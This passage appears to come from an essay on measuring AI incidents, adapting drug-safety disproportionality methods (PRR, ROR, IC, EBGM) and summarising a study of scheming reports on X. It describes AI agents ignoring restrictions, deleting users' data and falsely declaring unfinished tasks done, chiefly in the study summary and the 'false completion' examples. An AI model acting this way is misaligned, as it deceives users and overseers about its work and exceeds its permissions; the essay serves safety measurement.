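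### Tests, versions and evidence

Three of those 12 entries came from safety tests, and the OECD monitor also lists a study of AI agents in simulated environments. A test may be good evidence about a model, but it is not an event in deployment. If a test already supports the release claim, counting it as an incident would also use the same evidence twice.

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed are harder to classify because they happened during tests but affected real outside systems. They count as real incidents, but their rate should be calculated per test run rather than per customer conversation. An analyst should therefore record separately whether the model was being tested and whether anyone outside the test was affected.

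The analyst next has to identify the model involved, because a report may give only a product name. Model version is not among the six fields that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC share. The date of the event can often narrow the possibilities, but the analyst should mark a version inferred this way as an estimate. A report about an agent may name only the framework it runs on. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source framework for running agents on top of a separate language model, so a report that names only OpenClaw can't count against any particular model's release claim.

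Standards of evidence also differ widely. The OECD monitor's software accepted one account of job losses as an incident even though it described the information as "unverified and anonymous". When Li, Bickersteth and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, if a chatbot had persuaded someone to put down a pet, they coded the decision as a mistake that caused serious harm. Assuming the worst is reasonable when mapping possible harms, but it would inflate a count meant to contradict a developer's safety claims.

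Grading every report by the strength of its evidence and keeping the grade is more useful than discarding weak reports at the start. Analysts can then include weaker reports when looking for early warnings, but they should use only those with strong evidence when calculating a minimum rate, because each false report raises the supposed minimum.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same case definition and reach different totals, the definition is too vague or the reports contain too little information. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

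κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement between coders is especially misleading when cases are rare, as they are in most incident data. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of reports as cases and agree on 90% of all reports. Coders who each marked 10% at random would still agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

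A language model can serve as one of the coders. *A pragmatic classification framework* compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with small panels of people on two topics. The model's average agreement with people on whether an entry fully matched the question was 0.69 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, versus 0.56 and 0.68 among people. But for vehicles, the model did much worse than people at judging whether the harmful event was present (0.51 against 0.80).

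The researchers treat this as a basic check because there were only three or four people per topic. The scores also measure only which entries match, not how many harms each entry describes, so the tool could score well and still turn 12 entries into as many as 110,025 harms.

Published agreement scores can also be too high. Chen and colleagues report kappas of about 0.9, but they labelled their incidents in several rounds and kept the round with the best agreement. A fairer test would finalize the labelling instructions and then measure agreement on reports not used to develop them.

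### A worked example from social media

In April 2026, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Scheming in the wild*, a study that carries out most of these steps on a large scale. They searched for signs of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a model's users or developers intend. Their count also includes behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to those intentions. Typical cases involved agents that ignored restrictions, deleted data or claimed to have done work they had not done.

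The study collected posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of the evidence in the remaining posts from 0 to 9.

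| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates and tests | 698 |

A post scores 5 if it has clear evidence and scheming, or something related to it, is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the account open to some doubt. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure.

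The number of incidents depends heavily on the threshold, because 516 of the 698 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. "698 scheming incidents" would be a poor summary of the study, because most of the incidents only just met the standard for inclusion and that standard covers more than scheming.

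#### Removing duplicates

Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. They then merged groups that named the same product and type of action within 60 days if their wording was at least loosely similar, which left 690 groups. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts. They describe this review as manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

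The email deletion of 23 February accounted for 112 posts, so counting posts would have badly exaggerated that incident. The review also found that the software had undercounted cases by merging six posts about Claude deleting data, which described six different users' losses over more than two months.

Some duplicates probably remain. The review split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, but by the researchers' descriptions, two were later reports of events already in the group, and another was a round-up of several agents' failures. This barely affects a total of 698, but nobody reviewed the groups of two, and the method could also have left some posts about the same event in separate groups.

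#### How reliable was the scoring?

Two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a consensus is less erratic than one person's scores and because the researchers chose Opus for being the best of the nine models on those same posts.

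A bigger concern is how rare the cases were. Opus scored 183,420 posts in the main study, and only 895 of them, about 0.5%, reached the threshold. If Opus wrongly passed 0.2% of all the posts, about 367 of the 895 cases, or 41%, would be false. A test on 52 posts can't rule this out. By the rule of three, even if all 52 were irrelevant and Opus rejected every one, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%. A better check would have experts read a random sample of the 895 accepted posts to see how many were genuine, and a larger sample of the rejected posts to estimate how many Opus missed.

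#### What could inflate the trend

Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. The number of incidents per post that passed the first screen rose by a factor of about 2.9, so growth in online discussion seems to explain only part of the rise.

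A rough tripling in people's use of AI agents could account for the rest without any model becoming more likely to misbehave. This is plausible because OpenClaw and several models designed for agent work came out during those five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no data on how much people used agents, and they acknowledge that their method can't reliably track changes in a model's tendency to scheme.

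People may also have become better at documenting incidents. Adding a screenshot to a complaint can move it above the threshold, even if the event is no worse than before. The email deletion occurred in the last month, and the publicity may have encouraged others to post similar stories. The researchers' statistical tests show that day-to-day chance is very unlikely to have produced the rise, but they can't distinguish between these explanations.

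The study is most convincing as evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories and that news-based collections miss much of it. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers found. Their total combines incidents from many developers' models, so it can't contradict a numerical claim about any one model.

### What a usable report contains

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. In both, individual reports may be wrong but are still useful when combined. The comparison somewhat overstates the quality of social media reports, because people posting on X choose what to include, while the Yellow Card form has fields for specific information.

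Drug regulators generally require four things before they treat a report as a valid case: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Other details make the case easier to assess. Most have a close equivalent for AI:

| Drug case report | AI incident report |
|---|---|
| Patient | The people or systems affected, including non-users |
| Reporter | Name, role and contact details for follow-up |
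| Drug, dose and batch number | Product, model version, system prompt, tools and permissions |
| Reaction | What the system did and, separately, what harm followed |
| Dates of treatment and reaction | Dates when the incident began, was detected and ended |
| Other medicines and illnesses | Other systems involved, the user's instructions, any attempt to get around safeguards |
| Effect of stopping or restarting the drug | Whether the behaviour recurs when someone repeats the task |
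| Case number | An identifier that links the first report to later ones |

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that includes many of these fields and requires the model's name and version. Reporters would mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is better than forcing them to guess. They would also describe what the system did before suggesting a cause. If a reporter writes only that a model "schemed", a coder can't check that conclusion without knowing what happened.

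To check a safety claim made at release, an analyst also needs the transcript or a reference to the developer's log, and a note of whether the event occurred during a test. Members of the public often won't know the model version or system prompt, but the developer could fill in both from a log reference.

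## Screening reports for disproportion

Even well-documented reports rarely include figures on how much people used each product, so an outside analyst usually can't turn the counts into rates. The analyst can still check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. This comparison is called *disproportionality analysis*, and drug regulators routinely run it across their databases.

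In a hypothetical database of 20,000 AI incident reports, 800 concern model M and 200 allege a false completion, meaning that a model declared an unfinished task done. Twenty-four reports belong to both groups.

| | False completion | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 24 (*a*) | 776 (*b*) | 800 |
| All other systems | 176 (*c*) | 19,024 (*d*) | 19,200 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

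False completions make up 3% of M's reports but only 0.92% of the reports about other systems. A gap like this is called a *signal of disproportionate reporting* if it passes a preset statistical threshold. Such a signal is a reason to investigate M, but it does not establish that M is riskier than other models.

### Why the comparison works without exposure

Each cell in the table depends on the product of an event rate, an amount of use and a reporting probability. M's total use multiplies *a* and *b* by the same factor, so the ratio *a*/*b* is the same whether people ran M a million times or a billion. Likewise, the other systems' total use doesn't affect *c*/*d*.

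The reporting probability cancels too, under one condition. Let *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* be the true numbers of events behind the four cells. Suppose that the chance of a report depends on the product (*m* for M, *o* for other systems) and, separately, on the event (*e* for false completions, *f* for everything else). Then:

a = A × m × e

b = B × m × f

c = C × o × e

d = D × o × f

Dividing *a* × *d* by *b* × *c* removes all four factors, because each appears once above the line and once below it:

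(a × d) / (b × c) = (A × D) / (B × C)

Now suppose that people report M's false completions *k* times as often as these factors imply. The *k* does not cancel, so the reported ratio is *k* times the true one. The reported ratio is therefore accurate when reporting differs only between products or between events, but not when it also differs for the specific pair under study.

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) derived this condition for drugs in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*. Doctors may report more of everything about a newly launched drug, and they are more likely to report a fatal allergic reaction than a mild stomach upset. Neither habit distorts the ratio. Reports of hair loss do distort it, because patients on chemotherapy accept hair loss and seldom report it, while people who take the antifungal terbinafine, often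 to improve the look of their nails, report it fairly often.

Reports about AI products probably have similar problems. A programmer who checks every line of a coding assistant's work may ignore its false claim to have finished a task, while a customer who paid for an agent to work unsupervised complains about it. News coverage of one model's habit can also make users more likely to report it, an effect known as notoriety bias.

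Even when the condition holds, the ratio compares M's false completions with its other failures, not with how much M is used. If M had every kind of failure at twice its rivals' rate, the ratio would be 1 and the screen would not flag M. If M had the same rate of false completions as its rivals but only a third of their rate of other failures, the ratio would be 3, and M would look much as it does in the table despite being the safer model.

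### Two simple ratios

Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) for screening drug reports in 2001. It divides the event's share of one product's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 / 0.00917 = 3.27

A common rule, listed by Cutroneo and colleagues, requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports of the pair, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far a table departs from what would be expected by chance, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level. M's chi-square is 31.6, well above the threshold.

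The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) is the expression from the derivation above. Eugène van Puijenbroek and colleagues brought it into the screening of Dutch drug reports:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (24 × 19,024) / (776 × 176) = 3.34

Its 95% interval is

exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which gives 2.17 to 5.15 for M. The usual rule is at least three reports and a lower limit above 1. Of the four terms under the root, 1/*a* accounts for about 86% of the total, so the precision depends mainly on how many reports concern this exact pair. Adding thousands of reports about other systems would barely narrow the interval.

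The PRR and ROR are close when the event is rare, but only the ROR exactly cancels the event's reporting factor. If a campaign made people ten times as likely to report false completions by any system, M's ROR would stay at 3.34 but its PRR would fall to 2.79.

### Pulling small counts towards no effect

Suppose the same database has 50 reports about model Q, three of which allege a false completion. At the database-wide rate of 1%, Q would have 0.5 such reports, so three is six times the expected number. Q's PRR is 6.08 and its ROR is 6.40, with an interval of 1.98 to 20.7, so Q passes both rules and looks worse than M.

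But this evidence is limited. When the expected count is 0.5, chance alone produces three or more reports about 1.4% of the time. *Shrinkage* accounts for this by moving every ratio towards 1, most strongly when there are few data.

#### The information component

Andrew Bate and colleagues introduced the *information component* (IC) in 1998 to screen the World Health Organization's drug database. It starts from an expected count:

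E = (reports about the product × reports of the event) / all reports

For M, the expected count *E* is 800 × 200 / 20,000 = 8. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of *O*/*E*, where *O* is the observed count, so 0 means no disproportion, 1 means twice the expected count and 2 means four times. M's raw ratio is 24/8 = 3, which gives an IC of 1.58.

The shrunk version, associated with Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) and their *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, adds half a report to both counts:

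IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

This is like starting with a weak belief that nothing unusual is happening, with the same weight as seeing half a report when half a report was expected. The result is a weighted average of the raw ratio and 1, with a weight of E/(E + 0.5) on the raw ratio. For M that weight is 94%, so the ratio only falls from 3 to 2.88, and the IC is 1.53. For Q the weight is 50%, so the ratio falls from 6 to 3.5.

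Q's ratio is still higher than M's after shrinkage, so the usual rule looks at the lower limit of the IC's 95% interval and requires it to be above zero. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses this approximation:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For M, this is 1.53 − 0.67 − 0.02, or about 0.84, which corresponds to 1.8 times the expected count. For Q, it is 1.81 − 1.76 − 0.31, or about −0.26, so Q fails, though a fourth report would have raised the value above zero.

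#### The empirical Bayes geometric mean

The IC starts with the same weak belief for every database. William DuMouchel's *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM), developed in 1999 for the FDA's drug reports, estimates the starting belief from the data:

1. Calculate *O* and *E* for every pair of product and event in the database.
2. Fit a distribution to the underlying ratios of all those pairs. If most pairs are close to 1, the fitted distribution will be too.
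3. For each pair, combine that distribution with the pair's own counts to get an updated range of plausible ratios.
4. Take the geometric mean of that range as the EBGM, and its 5th percentile as a cautious lower limit, EB05.

DuMouchel's full method fits a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. A single gamma distribution is easier to follow. If its shape is α and its rate is β, then

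EBGM ≈ (α + O − 0.5) / (β + E)

Suppose the fit gives α = β = 2, which acts like two earlier reports where two were expected. M's EBGM is then 25.5/10 = 2.55, and Q's is 4.5/2.5 = 1.80. M now ranks above Q even without the lower limits.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Model M (24 reports, 8 expected) | Model Q (3 reports, 0.5 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, chi-square at least 4, three or more reports | 3.27: passes | 6.08: passes |
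| ROR | Lower limit above 1, three or more reports | 3.34, lower limit 2.17: passes | 6.40, lower limit 1.98: passes |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 1.53, lower limit 0.84: passes | 1.81, lower limit −0.26: fails |
| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | 2.55, EB05 1.82: fails | 1.80, EB05 0.79: fails |

M fails on the EBGM because its usual threshold is much stricter. The ROR and IC rules require good evidence that the ratio is above 1, while an EB05 threshold of 2 requires good evidence that it is at least 2.

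The same kind of disagreement occurs in real databases. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) screened the FDA's reports for a rare disorder of water balance. Of the 50 drugs with the most reports of it, 47 passed on the plain ROR, 40 on the IC and 32 on the EBGM. Thirty-eight passed on an ROR adjusted for age, sex, type of reporter and several other factors. A study that published only the plain ROR would have listed 15 more drugs than one that published only the EBGM.

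### Choosing a threshold

The choice of statistic matters less than the threshold the analyst sets. *PROTECT* (2016), from the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, summarises a five-year research project on drug monitoring. The project compared 15 screening rules in seven databases, found many measures equally effective, and advised choosing among them for ease of use and interpretation.

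EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. A true reaction may raise a patient's risk only modestly, and a high threshold for the ratio would miss it. In the EU's database, raising the minimum from three reports to five cut false alarms by 25% but also lost 12% of the true signals that the screen had caught early. A minimum of five would also have removed Q from the PRR and ROR lists.

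An analyst of AI incidents could reasonably start with the ROR, because its behaviour under uneven reporting is the best understood, and check it against the lower limit of the IC. Adding EB05 would suit a team that can investigate only a few signals, although its prior may be unreliable in a small database.

### Choosing what to compare

#### The comparison group

The calculation needs reports on other products as a baseline. EMA reasons that these reports cover a wide mix of drugs, most of them unconnected to the event, so they reflect how often patients suffer it anyway. For example, anyone on any medicine can have a heart attack. But most systems in a general AI incident database, such as face recognition systems, can't declare an unfinished task done, so reports about them can't provide a baseline for that failure.

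Suppose 12,000 of the 19,200 reports about other systems concern products that never carry out tasks for a user. Excluding them leaves 7,200 reports in the comparison group, and 176 (2.4%) allege a false completion. M's PRR falls from 3.27 to 1.23. Its ROR also falls to 1.23, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.90. The signal disappears even though M's own reports haven't changed.

Too narrow a comparison group can hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. It may stand out against all drugs but not against other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. They recommend screening against the full database first and using restricted groups as a check. The pilot study *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* explores one such restriction, calculating PRRs within a single therapeutic area.

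For AI, the main comparison should probably be with systems that could produce the event. Comparing against the full database would often show little more than that agents fail at agent tasks. The analyst should choose the comparison group before seeing the result, since two defensible choices lead to opposite conclusions in the example above.

#### The event

Drug regulators code reactions with a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, that arranges terms in levels. The EMA recommends screening at the second finest level and merging terms that a reporter couldn't reliably tell apart from a single case. AI failures have no equally settled vocabulary, so an analyst has to decide how finely to divide them.

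Suppose an analyst splits false completions evenly into six narrower events, such as "claimed that tests passed" and "claimed to have sent an email". M then has four reports of each against an expected 1.33, and all six events fail the IC rule. Merging too much can be just as bad. If the analyst combines false completions with 1,000 reports of other deception, on which M is average, M has 64 reports against an expected 48, and the lower limit of its IC drops to almost zero.

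#### The version

Of M's 800 reports, 600 might concern an old version and 200 a new one, with expected counts of 6 and 2 false completions. If the actual counts are 6 and 18, the old version matches its expected count and the new one has nine times its expected count. The combined ratio of 3 is too high for the old version and too low for the new one.

This is a reason to screen each version, but new versions start with few reports, and many reports don't include the version. A sensible compromise is to screen the model family and any version with enough reports. EMA also suggests watching how a ratio changes over time, but warns that a cumulative ratio responds slowly once many reports have built up. If a model changes but its name doesn't, an analyst would do better to recalculate the ratio from recent reports alone.

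#### Subgroups

Reports also differ by country, type of user and what people were doing with the product. *Stratification* calculates a result within each group and combines the results into one adjusted figure, whereas a *subgroup analysis* keeps them separate. Subgroup analysis consistently performed better in the tests EMA describes, with age and region among the most useful groupings. The gains came in large international databases and may not appear in small ones.

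A single ROR can hide differences between groups of patients. In one example from van der Heijden and colleagues' study, diuretics, which make the body shed water, had an ROR of 1.58 for signs of heart failure. The ROR was 1.29 among patients who weren't taking certain anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who were. These painkillers can make diuretics less effective. An analyst could check in the same way whether a failure is mostly associated with one model in combination with one agent framework or tool.

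### Testing thousands of pairs at once

A database with 100 models and 200 kinds of event has 20,000 model-event pairs to screen. If every pair had an expected count of 0.5 and there were no real effects, about 290 of them would reach three reports by chance. A pair with an expected count of 8 would reach 24 reports by chance only about four times in a million, so 20,000 such pairs would produce fewer than one such result on average.

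Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-monitoring studies, most of which did not deal adequately with this problem. Shrinkage and a higher minimum count both help, as does naming the pair in advance. If M's developer made a release claim about false completions and the analyst set out to check only that pair, there are no 19,999 other tests to correct for. But if the analyst noticed the pair because a screen flagged it, the same reports can't independently confirm the result, and the analyst needs new ones.

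All these calculations also treat reports as independent, which AI reports often aren't, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If 24 users copied one faulty prompt from a popular post, M's interval of 2.17 to 5.15 would be far too narrow. The analyst can test for this by counting each distinct prompt or cause once and running the screen again.

### How well screening works for drugs

The most direct test of a screen is to run it on old reports and see whether it would have found known reactions sooner. Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues did this in the EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in EudraVigilance post-authorization data* (2010), using the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official product information of the drugs in the study. The researchers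 applied a PRR rule that flags a reaction when the ratio's lower confidence limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports. They then compared the dates when the rule flagged these reactions with the dates when they were originally detected.

The screen flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before regulators raised them by their usual methods. It flagged another 79 later than the usual methods did, and did not flag the other 109 (27%) during the study. A review found a clear explanation for 111 of these 188 late or missed reactions. The screen produced 1,561 signals that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for every reaction it flagged early.

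These are good results for such a crude method, and the workload seems acceptable for a warning two years ahead. But the average lead only covers the 217 successes, and regulators would have gained that time only if someone had investigated each signal promptly and recognised it as real from the few reports then available. Some of the other signals may have been true reactions that regulators hadn't confirmed by the end of the study.

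Other tests give very different figures. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, the ROR found 60–87% of the known reactions in a set with slow onset, and at least 93% of its signals were correct. The share of correct signals depends heavily on what share of the tested pairs are true reactions. If a screen catches 60% of true reactions and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs, 92% of its signals will be correct when half of the pairs are true reactions, but only 11% when one pair in 100 is. Screening every model for every kind of failure is likely to be closer to the one-in-100 case.

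Signals also become less reliable the longer a drug has been on sale. A commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, attributes this partly to the growing number and variety of reports, which makes true signals harder to pick out. AI models might avoid some of that decline because companies replace them quickly. But a lead of 2.45 years is longer than many models stay in service, so a screen for AI would have to find problems within weeks or months, when reports are scarcest.

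### From patient forums to AI complaints

Many AI complaints look more like internet forum posts than drug report forms. Kürzinger, Schück and colleagues (2018) tested screening on such posts in *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France*. They used software to find possible side effects of three drugs in patients' posts from 2005 to 2015, with 327 other drugs for comparison. They then applied eight screening rules and checked the signals against those from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database.

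Depending on the rule, 29–51% of the VigiBase signals also appeared in the forums, and 51–75% of the forum signals also appeared in VigiBase. These figures measure agreement between two sets of reports, either of which could be wrong about a given drug. The study covered only 422 pairs that occurred in both sources.

According to the abstract, the forums gave an earlier signal in up to 38% of shared cases. That is 12 of 32 pairs under the most favourable rule, and the other rules give 21% to 33%. Under every rule, VigiBase was first at least half of the time, often for serious reactions that had probably sent the patient to a doctor. The forums did better on some complaints that patients notice themselves, such as stress and hunger, but they also detected some serious events early.

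The software also sometimes recorded the side effect only as "weight", which nobody could match to weight gain or weight loss. Posts that say a model "lied" or "went rogue" would be hard to classify for the same reason.

Screening AI incident reports for disproportion is not an established practice, and no well-known published example exists. Researchers, including Shaffer Shane and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues, have mostly counted, classified or tracked incidents. Nobody therefore knows how many of the signals from an AI screen would be real. EMA advises every organisation to measure a screen's performance on its own database, because results vary between databases even for drugs. Doing this for AI would require a list of confirmed model failures and the dates developers acknowledged them.

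Cutroneo and colleagues consider the method usable on databases with as few as 500 reports. But when so few reports are spread over many models and failures, most pairs of model and failure have an expected count well below one. Such a database could reveal a very large excess, such as Q with six or seven reports, but is unlikely to reveal a doubling.

### What a disproportion cannot give

A disproportion doesn't show how often an event happens. M's 24 reports could come from 100,000 tasks or from 100 million, and the table would look the same. If the developer had claimed at most one false completion per 1,000 tasks, a PRR of 3.27 would neither support nor contradict the claim, but it would give the developer a reason to check that claim before others.

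Disproportion also doesn't identify a cause. The ROR of 1.58 for diuretics and heart failure probably arose mainly because doctors prescribe diuretics to people who already have heart failure. Similarly, customers may give M longer and harder tasks than they give other models, and long tasks offer more chances to stop early and claim success. The analyst would have to compare similar tasks, or read the individual cases, to separate the effect of M's behaviour from the effect of the tasks people give it.

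Cutroneo and colleagues advise against ranking products by their ratios. Suppose that for every million tasks, model X has 30 false completions and 970 other failures, while model Y has 12 and 188. If people report every failure equally often, false completions make up 3% of X's reports and 6% of Y's. Y would have about twice the PRR even though it makes false completions less than half as often.

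Some studies have found that drugs with higher ratios tend to carry higher relative risks. EMA cites this correlation when it warns against setting thresholds too high. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation as weak to moderate and limited to certain kinds of reaction. They would use it to decide what to investigate first only when no better data exist. They also cite a review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or used the results to compare the safety of drugs.

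An ordinary ratio doesn't rule out a problem with a model either. Heavy reporting of the same event for another product can mask an excess, and a rare event may have too few reports to reach any threshold. Competing AI models may also share a flaw because developers trained them in similar ways. If every model on the market described unfinished tasks as complete at the same high rate, none would stand out.

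## Reporting biases that create or hide a disproportion

Model M's 24 reports of false completions passed three of the four screening rules, but the excess may come from how people report rather than how M behaves. Other biases hide a real excess.

### Publicity about one behaviour

Notoriety bias, the extra reporting that publicity brings, could produce M's result by itself. Suppose users would ordinarily have sent in 8 reports of false completions by M and the same 776 reports of its other failures. False completions would then make up 1.02% of M's reports, compared with 0.92% for other systems, and the PRR would be 1.1. If a widely read article describes M declaring unfinished work done, and three times as many of the affected users send in a report, the 8 reports become 24 and the PRR becomes 3.3, although M's behaviour hasn't changed.

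The best-known medical example is the reporting of autism after the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine, which does not cause autism. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) traced the VigiBase reports linking the two. There was one report up to 1998. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a connection and the media repeated it, there were 42, when 0.4 were expected.

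With AI, the extra reports may well be true. All 24 of M's reports could describe real false completions, in which case they would still count towards a minimum rate. The bias distorts only the comparison with systems whose users read no such article.

To check whether publicity created a disproportion, an analyst can recalculate the ratio month by month and mark the dates of major news stories. A ratio that stays near 1 until a story appears and then jumps suggests publicity. It isn't proof, because journalists also write about failures that are becoming more common, and a new version of the system may have come out in the same week. If many of the new reports describe events from before the story, the part of the jump they account for reflects a change in reporting.

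A *negative control* is a comparison in which the suspected cause can't have had an effect. An older version of a model provides a good one if the developer still serves it unchanged. If false-completion reports about that version also jump in the week of the article, the model's behaviour can't explain the jump, though a change in the tasks users give it still might.

### Spillover to similar products

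Publicity about one product can also increase reports about its competitors. Fusaroli and colleagues note that autism reports rose for other vaccines too. Cutroneo and colleagues give an example from cholesterol-lowering drugs: after the statin cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of severe muscle breakdown increased for the other statins.

After an article about M, users of other AI agents may start checking whether their own agent finished the job. If reports of false completions tripled for every system, M's ROR would fall back to 1.1. This spillover can offset some of the notoriety bias against M, but it also makes other agents look worse than products that nobody associates with the story.

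Publicity is especially likely to distort the PRRs of new products. In 2003, a British television programme covered warnings about suicide and SSRIs, a class of antidepressants. *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance* (Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues, 2009) describes how cumulative PRRs then made escitalopram, the newest drug in the class, look much worse than the others. Older drugs have many reports from before the publicity, so a surge in new reports changes their cumulative PRRs less.

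A news story can make a newly released model look worse than an older one, even if users report the two identically after the story. Suppose the old model had 900 reports before the story, 9 of them about false completions, and the new model had none. Each then receives 100 reports, 5 of them about false completions. False completions now make up 1.4% of all the old model's reports and 5% of the new model's. Comparing the models over the same dates removes the difference, but it also discards 900 of the old model's 1,000 reports.

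### How much publicity matters in practice

Drug researchers now worry less about notoriety bias than they once did. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined reports following FDA safety alerts. As a negative control, they gave each drug a sham alert dated five quarters before the real one. Among the 43 drugs with enough history for this comparison, total reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Reports of the specific reaction named in the alert rose by at least half after 10 of 61 real alerts and 14 of 61 sham ones.

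Ravindra Reddy, Viswam and colleagues (2019), in *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, measured disproportion directly for 31 drugs. After an alert or a label change, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) rose for 14 of them and fell for 17.

These results are good evidence that a typical FDA alert doesn't flood the database with reports, but weaker evidence about the rare, widely publicized story. Hoffman's team counted reports without calculating any disproportion, and left out the quarter in which the alert appeared, so they would have missed a short spike. They also required at least five reports of the reaction in the quarter before the alert, which would have excluded a case like MMR and autism. The sham dates fell earlier in each drug's life, when its use was probably growing faster, which could make real alerts seem to have little effect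 by comparison. Four of the five authors worked for a company that analyses this database. Ravindra Reddy and colleagues conclude that the bias does not exist there, but acknowledge that a few alerts had a strong and immediate effect.

An analyst therefore shouldn't dismiss a signal merely because it followed publicity. But publicity may bias AI incident data more than it biases the FDA's data. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news articles, so journalists' interest in a behaviour directly affects whether an event enters the database.

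### The early peak in reporting

Reports about a drug supposedly increase for about two years after its launch and then decline. This is called the *Weber effect*, after J. C. P. Weber, who described it in 1984 for anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years.

Weber attributed the decline after the peak to mild reactions, and noted that reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. Serious reactions therefore make up a larger share of reports as the total falls, whereas a decline that affected all kinds of report equally would leave the proportions unchanged. Suppose a new model draws 500 reports in its first quarter and 200 in the same quarter a year later, with 10 reports of deleted data each time. The share of deletions rises from 2% to 5% only because people report fewer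 small annoyances.

In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) found that the ratio of serious to non-serious reports rose after the first six months on sale for all five drugs they studied. During those six months, company representatives in Japan regularly visit hospitals to collect reports. An AI developer that asks users for feedback at launch and then stops could produce the same shift.

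The peak is far from universal. In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for three quarters and then stayed roughly level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only six had a significant one. The researchers had no figures on how much each drug was used, so reports per patient could have fallen even when the count stayed level. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the classic peak in one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy.

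Some early peaks in reports also reflect real harm. A Japanese company largely avoided selective reporting by monitoring every patient who took its arthritis drug iguratimod. According to *Effectiveness of drug safety measures*, reactions were most common just after launch and declined significantly once the company introduced precautions. AI developers also fix flaws in the weeks after a release, so a falling count may mean the model improved.

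Researchers sometimes use the term "Weber effect" too loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect" in reports that peaked in 2019, decades after the drug went on sale. Because the pattern is so unreliable, it would be a mistake to apply a standard correction for a model's age. It is better to compare each model with others at the same age. There may be few such models, however, and a modest excess could then go unnoticed.

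### Masking

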